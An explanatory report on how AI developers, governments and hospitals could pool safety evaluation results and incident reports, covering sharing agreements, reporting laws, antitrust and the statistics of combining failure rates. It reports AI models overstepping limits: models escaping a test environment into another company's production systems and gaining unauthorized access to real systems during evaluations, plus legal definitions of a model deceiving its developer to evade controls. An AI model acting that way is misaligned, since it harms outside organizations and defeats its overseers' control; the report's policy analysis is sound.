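# Pooling safety evaluation results among organizations that do not trust one another

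## What would organizations pool, and why do they keep it to themselves?

Organizations that build, buy or oversee artificial intelligence test it for dangerous behaviour and record what goes wrong in use. They keep much of this knowledge to themselves. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic knows how its own models behave under its own tests, a hospital knows how a diagnostic system performed on its own patients, and a national body knows what the companies in its country have told it. In a pool, several organizations combine such data to learn something none of them could learn alone. The organizations that contribute are its members, and whoever runs it is the operator, whether or not the operator can see the members' data.

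A safety evaluation is a test of whether an AI system can do, or tends to do, something harmful. Some sources, such as Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), use the term only for tests of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, not for tests of specific capabilities. An incident is an event in which a system caused harm, and a near miss is one that could have caused harm but did not. Few people in the field dispute that sharing such information would help. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than twenty industry leaders, officials and experts ranked information and incident sharing as the second most important work in AI security, after a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage.

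### What a pool could hold

Evaluation scores are the easiest thing to combine. A score is the number of failures out of the number of trials, such as a model complying with four of 1,000 harmful requests. Two developers can combine their scores by adding up the failures and the trials, as long as they asked comparable questions and graded the answers the same way.

Counts of incidents and near misses are also numbers, but they depend much more on definitions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared the definitions in use and found that they differ on whether near misses count. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes them, while the definitions of the OECD (an intergovernmental economic body) and the EU's AI Act require harm that has already happened. There is also no agreement on whether a recurring failure is one incident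 or many, so a developer that logs every affected user could look a thousand times worse than one that logs every underlying fault.

An incident count also depends on how hard an organization looks for incidents. In an analysis of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors accounted for the rest, so a company that ignores its users' complaints will count fewer incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts (logs of what a model did during a test) and found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts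 and found nothing else as severe.

Three in 141,000 is about one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The events are nearly the same, but the apparent rate falls by a factor of 2,500 because the larger set also includes much material from other kinds of testing and training. If a pool collected only incident counts, it would record four incidents, and its members would learn almost nothing about how often such incidents happen.

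Written accounts of incidents describe what the system did, in what order, and why, which the counts leave out. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, offers a scheme for writing them. As Sidhu and colleagues summarize it, an investigator looks for causes in the system itself (such as its training data), in its circumstances (such as the tools it could use, or hostile instructions planted in its input) and in errors such as misreading a request. Investigators need activity logs to tell these apart, and the logs contain much that companies and their customers would rather keep private.

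Finally, organizations could pool artifacts, which are useful only if somebody reads them. Examples include jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, and descriptions of unpatched software flaws. Artifacts cannot be usefully combined by averaging or other arithmetic. Rival companies do sometimes exchange them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that the member firms of the Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, have shared collections of jailbreaks and security vulnerabilities.

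### What members want from it

One thing a member might want is a common rate: how often do systems of this kind fail? Dangerous failures are often rare, and rare events are hard to measure alone. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 trials and sees no failures. The true rate need not be zero. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, independently of the others, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *n* at 1,000, that chance drops to 5% when *p* reaches about 3/1,000. So the developer can put a 95% upper limit of about 0.3% on the failure rate, and no better. (Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 is there because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.)

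If six developers each run 1,000 trials, again without a failure, they have 6,000 clean trials together, and the upper limit falls to 3/6,000, or 0.05%. More trials also make it more likely that someone will notice a problem in the first place. If a failure occurs once in 2,000 trials on average, a developer running 1,000 trials has about a 39% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with about 95% for the six developers together.

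This assumes that the six are measuring the same rate. If one model is worse than the others, the 0.05% is a limit on the average of the six, and the bad model could still be failing at 0.3%, the limit its owner had already. Automated trials are also often cheap, so a developer that wants 6,000 of them may be able to run them alone. Pooling is more valuable where trials are scarce, as with incidents in real use, tests that need human experts, and patients with an uncommon disease.

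A member may also want to know how it compares with its peers, for example whether a failure rate of 0.3% is normal or embarrassing. For this it needs the others' scores on the same test, or at least their median or its own rank. A total gives it only the average, which one very bad member can shift a lot.

Organizations would also pool warnings, for which numbers are of little use. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how the company then went back through its own test records. Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published the first three of the incidents counted above.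 It knew where to search from OpenAI's account, and a bulletin reading "one developer, one incident" would hardly have been enough. Anthropic's later report added that all four of its incidents had occurred in evaluations built by the same outside partner, which is relevant to anyone else who buys tests from that partner.

Gekker and colleagues think this kind of case is typical, and that when one organization discovers a failure, the others often don't learn of it until it happens to them. They also point out that AI changes so fast that a vulnerability found today may be irrelevant within months, so a warning is useful only if it is shared quickly.

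A common rate needs only scores or counts with their denominators, while a member's standing needs scores that can be compared individually. Warnings need written accounts or artifacts. A method that adds up numbers while hiding each of them can produce the rate and, with more work, the standing, but it can't convey warnings because somebody has to read them.

### What members fear, and from whom

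The obvious worry is that rivals will learn from the results. A safety score can also measure ability (a model that gives competent help with a dangerous pathogen is good at biology), and a competitor can use a list of failures to find a product's weaknesses. Anthropic's dealings with outside evaluators suggest that this concern remains strong even when a company has decided to be open. In October 2026 it began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier (the most capable) models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company did not simply publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

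The following month, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed what it could not discuss, but readers still have to trust it for much of the reasoning that connects the evidence to the conclusions.

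*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with incident reports for AI agents, observes that a rare combination of categories can identify whoever filed a report, even if the report leaves out their name. It also notes that organizations may underreport because they worry about exposing intellectual property.

Regulators and courts worry members for a different reason, their power to compel and punish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns that sharing quickly loses its value once participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It argues that companies will rationally limit what they share if joining a pool can trigger a duty to report to the government. The Forum's members would carry such duties, so it can be expected to favour narrow ones, but academic work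 describes much the same problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* says organizations are unsure of their liability both when they share information about an incident and when they document it at all. Their concern makes sense, because a frank internal account of what went wrong would be especially useful to a plaintiff's lawyer. Gekker and colleagues also list antitrust law as a barrier, since competitors who exchange confidential information may look like a cartel.

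Some members couldn't share everything even if they wanted to. Privacy rules and confidentiality agreements can stop a company from passing logs to outside investigators, or from keeping them at all. Hospitals face similar limits on sharing patient records.

The press is a smaller threat, but a real one for anyone who publishes counts. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, a September 2026 story for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The summary at the top of the story described the scale as a sign of "control problems". It may be, but a company that looks hard for incidents would also have many investigations. A company that expects its count to be read as a sign of control problems has a reason to look less hard, or to keep the count to itself.

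A pool would be convenient for attackers. A jailbreak is as useful to a criminal as to the engineer trying to block it, and a pool would put jailbreaks from, say, six developers in one place. METR (2026), which handles sensitive material from several developers, disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. It also reported that in May attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried to get at internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes nobody reached sensitive information in either case. It classed both events as near misses and spent more on security.

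The remaining fear, held by those who write the tests, is that their questions will end up in the training data for a developer's next model. The model can then score well because it has seen the answers, and the score no longer measures what it was meant to. This can happen without any intent to cheat, and the test's owner can't take the questions back. A national body with a carefully built set of questions about biological weapons therefore has two reasons not to hand it over. The questions may be dangerous to publish, and they are much less useful once a developer has them.

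### Four ways to pool

The oldest arrangement is a trusted third party, an operator that sees every member's data and promises not to reveal it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes one case, in which the nonprofit examined nonpublic information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a single report on risk. Members have to trust the operator to keep its promise and to protect their data from theft.

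Secure aggregation computes a total from members' numbers without revealing any member's number to anyone else, including the operator. In a common version, each member disguises its number with random amounts that cancel out when the operator adds up all the disguised numbers. Secure aggregation is a form of secure multi-party computation, in which parties compute a joint result from inputs they keep secret.

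In federated evaluation, a model's owner sends a copy of the model to each data holder, such as a hospital, which tests it on its own records and returns only the scores. This lets data holders avoid sharing their records, but it requires the owner to give them the model.

A secure enclave is a part of a chip that encrypts the data it processes, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Members send in their data, and only the agreed result comes out. Before sending anything, they can request an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that identifies exactly which software the enclave is running. This means they trust the chip's manufacturer more than the operator.

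Whichever of these a pool uses, its members will want to know who sees the data and how anyone can tell whether it is true. Keeping the data private and verifying it tend to conflict. An operator that reads every record can notice one that looks wrong and ask to see the logs behind it. With secure aggregation, an invented number is added to the total just like an honest one, and nobody can check the individual figures afterwards. If a hospital returns only a score, the model's owner has to take it on trust. An attestation establishes which program ran inside the enclave, but a member can still feed that program false results.

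## What do AI developers and governments share now, and what does the law protect?

The frontier developers pool information under a contract, without cryptography or special chips. On March 28, 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to exchange information about risks particular to frontier AI. The Forum had spent about a year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It had also tried sharing on a smaller scale. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify their researchers' counterparts at the other firms.

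### What the six firms exchange

The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories of information. The first is flaws in models, such as jailbreaks or data poisoning (planting harmful examples in a model's training data). The second is threats, meaning attempts to break into or manipulate models, and the people behind them. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as offensive hacking, acting autonomously or helping with biological weapons.

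Most of this consists of written accounts and artifacts, so it is more useful for issuing warnings than for calculating rates. A firm could report a test score under the third category, but the Forum's published descriptions include no requirement that it do so or that two firms run the same test.

Recipients may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, planning for incidents and generating training data to close known safety gaps. The list does not include using a rival's disclosure to make a product more capable. This limit is hard to enforce, because once an engineer at one firm has read how another firm's model failed, nobody can trace everything the engineer does with that knowledge.

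In its brief account of the first year, the Frontier Model Forum calls the results promising and credits the exchange with concrete improvements at member firms. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, adds that the firms used the agreement to develop guidance on questions that could serve either legitimate research or an attack, along with datasets for testing how models answer them. A shared dataset is the closest thing here to pooled evaluation, since six firms that ask their models the same questions can at least begin to compare the answers.

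Neither that update nor the longer brief of May 2026 reports how many items were shared, who contributed them, how quickly they reached other firms or what any particular recipient changed as a result. The firms may have exchanged two collections of jailbreaks or two hundred, and one firm may have supplied nearly all of them. There are decent reasons to keep the items themselves secret, but a yearly count seems unlikely to help an attacker. Without one, outsiders have to rely on the Forum's own claim that the pool works.

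In February the Forum planned a pilot for sharing with firms outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on this. It also wants to explore sharing with governments.

*OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (Bloomberg, April 2026) reported that these three Forum members were also using the channel to share information about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper model on the answers of a more capable one. Outsiders can do this by sending a model huge numbers of questions through many accounts, so signs of it at one company can help another recognize the same customer. This information is much easier to share than a list of one's own failures, because all three companies lose money to copying and the suspected copiers are outside the pool. Even so, Bloomberg's sources described the exchange as limited,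 because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the same three companies hope to launch a second body by early 2027, a standards organization without government oversight. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that its model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. Unlike the body The Information describes, FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

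### Channels run by the US government

In January 2025 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published a playbook on how companies, federal agencies and foreign partners can voluntarily share AI security information with it (CISA, 2025). That July the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). ISACs already serve industries such as banking, water and health care. Companies report attacks to their industry's ISAC, and its staff warn the other members.

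Progress on an AI information-sharing center was slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, told reporters that a draft memo was still circulating among agencies and that he had no timeline. Cybersecurity Dive noted that the center would be the first of its kind for a technology instead of an industry. Andersen also wanted to avoid copying what the private sector already had, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. That may be difficult, because the information technology industry already has its own center, IT-ISAC. Its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* had argued that attackers use AI as one tool among many, and that the government could already send its warnings through existing centers. IT-ISAC would lose some of its role to a new center, so it isn't neutral. A private group in Florida had also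 taken the name AI-ISAC in October 2025.

The government moved faster on software flaws. In July 2026, following an executive order of June 2, it launched Gold Eagle, which brings AI developers together with companies that run essential services. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reports that Gold Eagle includes developers of open-source models. AI models can now find many flaws in other people's software, and Gold Eagle was meant to keep companies from duplicating the work of finding and fixing them. A senior official told The Record that its administrators were also building a way to distribute information about the flaws without leaking it.

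The plan shrank within a month. According to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026), a CISA fact sheet of August 14 recast Gold Eagle as a layer that sorts reports and removes duplicates before they enter an older disclosure platform. Commentators also worried that a single store of unpatched flaws would attract attackers. Gold Eagle handles flaws that AI finds in banking or hospital software, so a report that a model lied to its developer or escaped from a test environment has no obvious place in it.

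A third channel is for operators of critical infrastructure. From 2006 they met officials through a framework called CIPAC, until the Trump administration abolished it in early 2025. Its meetings were exempt from the rules on open government meetings, so, as CyberScoop explains, companies and officials could talk in private and at short notice. CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, arrived on July 1, 2026. Andersen had said that it would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators with no clear place in the old framework. But Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out that the charter drops the liability protection that companies valued most in CIPAC. That protection had let executives discuss incidents in a group without worrying about antitrust or regulators. A hospital can therefore use ANCHOR-CI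 to tell other hospitals and an official about a failed AI system, but with less legal protection than it would have had under CIPAC.

The newest body is an AI task force, which President Trump announced in October 2026. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that it did not include CISA, the agency with the closest ties to infrastructure operators. On November 12 the task force discussed how to get operators to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal consequences, and possible standards for how developers report safety incidents. According to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), which relays Reuters, the talks produced no new protection.

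### What passes between governments

National AI safety institutes share testing methods more readily than confidential material. Nine countries and the EU launched an international network of these institutes in November 2024, and a year later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members compare ways of testing models and have run several joint tests. Developers give institutes confidential material under separate agreements, such as those that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the American institute in August 2024. The network is not based on a treaty and gives other members no right to see that material.

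Companies and governments have both signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 9, 2026. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) counted six countries and ten companies among the signers, including France, Canada, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The signers promise to alert one another to serious incidents, which would pool warnings across borders. But the text sets no deadline for these alerts, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the promise does not cover them.

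A month later, a real warning took a different route. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 5, 2026) disclosed that the two companies' unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first, and they have not named the algorithms or released their methods. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

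Here a government acted as the trusted third party, and the public learned almost nothing about the weaknesses. Withholding the details can work in this case because anyone can move to the newer post-quantum standards, which the companies believe are unaffected, without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. OpenAI's warning in July was different, because other developers needed its details to act on it.

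### What developers must report

The channels described so far are voluntary, but California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law applies to developers that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) reports that New York uses the same threshold and the EU uses 10²⁵.

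SB 53 recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

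Only the last can occur without anyone being harmed, so most near misses fall outside the duty.

The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 1, 2027, the office must publish an annual summary of the incidents in anonymized and aggregated form, without anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The summary will draw on a small pool of reports that companies must submit and the office can see in full. Its likely weakness is too few reports. If the office receives only one in a year, leaving out the company's name may do little to hide which company it was, and if it receives none, readers will learn little about how close anyone came to an incident.

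The EU's AI Act places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models above the 10²⁵ threshold. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets deadlines for the first report: two days if the model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta declined to sign the code but is still bound by the Act.

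Another part of the EU law covers high-risk systems, which often include hospitals' diagnostic tools. Makers of these systems have to report serious incidents to national authorities, although most such reports for AI in medical devices are made under the older device rules. The high-risk requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

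The EU rules for general-purpose models do not provide for a public annual summary like California's. Neither system gives developers the details of one another's reports, so a developer that wants to learn from a rival's accident still needs a pool.

Several bills in Congress would add a federal reporting duty. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from July 2026, would have developers report critical incidents to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a slimmer successor, the FRONTIER Act, which keeps the incident reporting and independent audits but overrides state law more narrowly. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, as Faegre Drinker summarizes it, a company that shuts down a model or cuts off a dangerous user would have 15 days to report it, and violations could cost up to $2 million a day. Because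 this duty applies only to companies that act, it could give them a reason to hesitate.

### Can rivals exchange results without breaking antitrust law?

American antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Exchanging information with a competitor is not automatically illegal. Courts usually weigh the exchange's effects, considering how concentrated the market is, how recent and specific the information is, and whether it concerns prices, costs or output. Frontier AI is concentrated in a handful of firms, which raises the legal risk of an exchange, but sharing the rate at which a model helps with dangerous requests is less risky than sharing prices.

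Still, test results can affect competition, because rivals may learn from a score on an unreleased model that a launch is close and how good the product will be. What the firms do afterwards matters even more. If six developers compare results and each fixes its own model, they have a good defence. A court would look much more closely at an agreement that none of them will release a model until all have passed a test, because that agreement restricts output, even if the reasons for it are excellent.

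For years, organizations had a simple test for whether they could safely exchange statistics. In 1996 guidance for health care, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described a "safety zone" in which they would not normally challenge a survey of prices or wages. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to draw on at least five contributors, none of which supplied more than 25% of it. The results also had to keep readers from identifying any contributor's data. Other industries adopted the test too.

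Six AI developers could have met the conditions, but only narrowly. If five of them each contributed 1,000 trials to a common failure rate, the sixth could contribute at most 1,666 without exceeding a quarter of the total. If two developers left the pool, the remaining four would fail the conditions however evenly they divided the trials. The three-month rule suits a yearly statistic but would delay a warning too long for it to be useful.

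The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July, and neither replaced it with a new numerical test. Doha Mekki, then a senior antitrust official at the department, argued in a speech that the old conditions no longer made an exchange safe, because modern software can extract useful predictions from old data and an intermediary that combines everyone's figures can make coordination easier. Secure aggregation can guarantee that no member sees another's number, but it can't guarantee that the total has no effect on competition, which is what a court will examine. A pool may still adopt the five-contributor and 25% limits as a sign of good faith, but they no longer guarantee it any legal protection.

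The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors do not set a safe number of participating firms either. Firms have to judge for themselves whether the information is commercially sensitive. The Commission is less concerned about data that is old and aggregated so that nobody can work out an individual firm's figures, which is harder to achieve in a market with few firms. It suggests restricting who sees the raw data, for example to an independent third party or to a small "clean team" kept away from business decisions. It also warns that a one-way disclosure can break the rules, since a competitor that receives sensitive information and does not object may have taken part in an unlawful exchange.

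US law offers one partial protection. Research ventures that register with the government under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act can limit what private plaintiffs recover in antitrust suits to their actual damages, instead of the usual triple. PolicyRisk's *Information Warfare Consortium Adds 26 New Members* describes a recent defence consortium that registered. A pool for evaluation research might qualify, but registration would only reduce the damages it would owe if it lost a case.

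### Is the 2015 cyber-sharing law still in force?

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA, also the initials of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency) is in force until December 11, 2026, unless Congress acts. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods in temporary funding laws. The current one, dated September 2, 2026, set the December expiration.

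The law offers most of what members of a pool would want. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, lists confidentiality and protection from regulatory enforcement, from liability for sharing information about cyber threats and defences, and from antitrust law for companies that work together on cybersecurity. The law covers sharing between companies as well as with the government.

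The law may not cover some AI safety results. It protects "cyber threat indicators", which include methods of defeating a security control, and it defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. Details of a break-in at a developer clearly qualify, and a jailbreak that makes a model reveal a customer's data probably does too. It is much less clear whether a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen qualifies, because the computer system still works as before and the danger is to people. A score for how often a model deceives its users seems even less likely to qualify. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the present definitions could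 arguably cover much of what AI needs, but that Congress should add topics such as distillation attacks.

Gold Eagle's position is also uncertain because, as Faegre Drinker (2026) observed in August, neither the executive order nor the White House's announcement cites the 2015 law as its legal basis. Wiley Rein advises participants to check whether the law covers them and, if not, to look for protection in contracts.

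A long renewal has support in both parties. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) describes a push in November to extend the law by ten years through the annual defence bill. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked this. He wants an amendment that would stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech, and Roll Call found little sign that either side would change its position.

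### Must sharing be kept apart from reporting?

The Forum argues that taking part in a pool should never trigger a duty to report to the government, because firms would then share less. This is hard to object to if it means only that telling five rivals about a failure should not in itself create a duty. The rules in California and the EU already work that way, because the duty depends on the incident. A developer whose model causes a death must report it whether or not it has told the Forum, so staying silent there doesn't remove the duty. However, California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident, and a message to rivals is dated proof that it knew.

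The argument is a much weaker reason to keep a pool's contents from regulators. The Forum suggests that near misses and early signs of trouble belong in voluntary channels. When OpenAI's models escaped, they reached another company's production systems, but nobody was killed or injured, so under SB 53 the incident would probably count only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. The EU's code would cover it more easily because it has a category for serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI chose to publish, but if it had told only the Forum, five competitors would have known about an incident of obvious public importance and the state might not have. In an open letter to Congress that July, the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) argued more broadly that companies should not run tests with real-world consequences without enforceable rules on containment and independent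 oversight, since the public and other organizations bear much of the risk.

The Forum's point about definitions is better. If a law requires reports of anything "concerning", cautious lawyers will either report everything or discourage engineers from writing things down. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. But this is a reason to draft the reporting duty carefully, whether or not a voluntary pool exists.

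The limited evidence suggests that legal exposure matters less to existing members than the Forum fears. Daniel did not see "too much change" in sharing while the 2015 law's future was in doubt, though the uncertainty may have discouraged newcomers. That observation concerns liability, but the Forum's own history is more relevant to reporting duties. The EU's duty began in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and the Forum was still describing its exchange as a success in May 2026. The six firms might have shared much more without those duties. The Forum could support its argument by publishing how many items its members shared before and after each law took effect.

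## Can results from different organizations be added together?

Even if the members of a pool are willing to share and the law allows it, the combined number may not mean much. Suppose Lab A sees 10 failures in 1,000 trials and Lab B sees 10 in 100. Adding their results gives 20 failures in 1,100 trials, or 1.8%. Averaging their separate rates of 1% and 10% gives 5.5%, and neither figure describes either lab.

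Chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If both labs had the same true failure rate, the probability that ten or more of the 20 failures would occur in Lab B's 100 trials would be about two in a million.

The combined rate also depends on how much each lab tests. Suppose that a year later both labs have halved their failure rates, but Lab A runs fewer trials and Lab B runs more:

| | First year | Second year |
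|---|---|---|
| Lab A | 10 in 1,000 (1%) | 1 in 200 (0.5%) |
| Lab B | 10 in 100 (10%) | 40 in 800 (5%) |
| Combined | 20 in 1,100 (1.8%) | 41 in 1,000 (4.1%) |

The combined rate more than doubles even though both labs have improved. The average of the two labs' rates falls from 5.5% to 2.75%, but it gives one lab's 100 trials as much weight as the other's 1,000, so a lab that runs few trials can change the average a lot.

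### Averaging labs that differ

Statisticians who combine medical trials have the same problem, and they often use a random-effects model. It treats each lab's true rate as drawn from a distribution with an unknown mean and an unknown standard deviation, τ. A lab's observed rate then differs from the mean both because its true rate is different and because its limited number of trials adds noise. If *v* is the variance due to noise, the model gives the lab a weight proportional to 1/(*v* + τ²).

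If τ is zero, all labs share one true rate, and the weights follow the number of trials. This gives 1.8% for Labs A and B. If τ is much larger than the noise, the weights are nearly equal, which gives about 5.5%. So choosing between the two averages means deciding how much the labs really differ. (In practice analysts usually work with the logarithm of the odds, because a rate can't fall below zero, but the reasoning is the same.)

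Six labs are too few to give a good estimate of τ, the spread in true rates between labs. Even if each lab ran enough trials to eliminate the noise, and the true rates were normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for τ would run from about 0.6 to 2.5 times the spread observed among the six. With 60 labs, it would run from about 0.85 to 1.2 times the observed spread. Noise in real tests makes the estimate worse.

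It is also unclear what population six frontier developers would be a sample of. Hospitals differ in their patients and equipment, and a pool of them can use the spread in their results to predict how a system will perform at another hospital. There are few other frontier developers whose results a pool could predict. Publishing the six rates side by side would be most informative, but the members wanted to avoid that.

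### What has to match

If Lab B reports a failure rate about ten times Lab A's, its model may really be that much worse, or the labs may have tested differently. Suppose both labs test the same model, which gives a harmful answer on 1% of attempts. Lab A asks each question once and reports 1%. Lab B asks each question ten times and records a failure if any of the ten answers is harmful. If the attempts are independent, Lab B will report 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%.

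Members therefore have to agree on the number of attempts and use the same questions, or at least equally hard ones. They need to know which version of a model each lab tested, and whether the lab left on safeguards such as filters that block harmful answers. Testing with the filters on measures the product that customers use, while testing without them measures the underlying model. Members also have to allow the same tools and the same amount of computing, since a model that invents facts when answering from memory may get them right if it can search the web.

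How closely evaluation methods must match depends on the purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always using the same graders and scoring rules, but allows prompts and settings to vary if the aim is to find the most a model can do. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. This advice is sensible for a single evaluator but awkward for a pool, because it is much harder to check that an organization got the best out of its model than that it used a particular prompt. A developer also has little reason to try hard to get the best out of its model if success means a worse safety score.

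Pooled results need a separate rule for counting refusals. Suppose one model refuses 70 of 100 factual questions and gets 10 of the other 30 wrong, while a second refuses 5 and gets 32 of the other 95 wrong. The first model's error rate is 10% and the second's is 32% if all questions are counted, but the rates are almost equal, at 33% and 34%, if only answered questions are counted. If the questions were instead requests for help with a crime, refusing would be the right answer.

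### The institutes' joint tests

Government AI institutes have tried running common tests across countries. *International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes three rounds of testing by members of the international network. The first two took place in November 2024 and February 2025, and the network published the third round's results in July 2025. The aim was to improve testing methods more than to rank models.

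*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second round, which covered ten languages, including English, Japanese, Telugu and Kiswahili. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaking, some of them from the industry benchmark AILuminate. Singapore tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, on these prompts. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves, on slightly different computing set-ups. A third AI model graded the answers, and then people at the institutes graded them too.

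The choice of grader made a large difference to the results. Of 400 Japanese answers from one model, the AI grader found 41 unacceptable (about 10%) and the human graders found 81 (about 20%). The AI grader counted 67 refusals, while the human graders counted 152. The human graders could see the AI's verdicts, so the gap might have been wider if they had worked blind.

Human graders differed as well. Two of them read similar answers, one in English and one in French, about how someone might disable copyright protection, and only the one who read the French answer thought it had enough detail to act on. Translation also changed some of the questions. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent. A prompt about copying a T.S. Eliot poem no longer tested anything for the Canadian graders, because the copyright had expired in Canada.

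These problems did not ruin the exercise. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and the other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, not to the graders' opinions. But they had a shared grading guide and one institute running the main tests, which is more than a pool of rival developers has today.

The third round tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that two models attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, all involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information. An agent could pass a malicious task only by refusing outright, but it failed a harmless one if it refused. The graders therefore had to agree on which tasks were malicious, and they sometimes disagreed, for example over whether it is acceptable to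 send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name. Some graders also forced every case into pass or fail, while others more readily marked a case as "not applicable".

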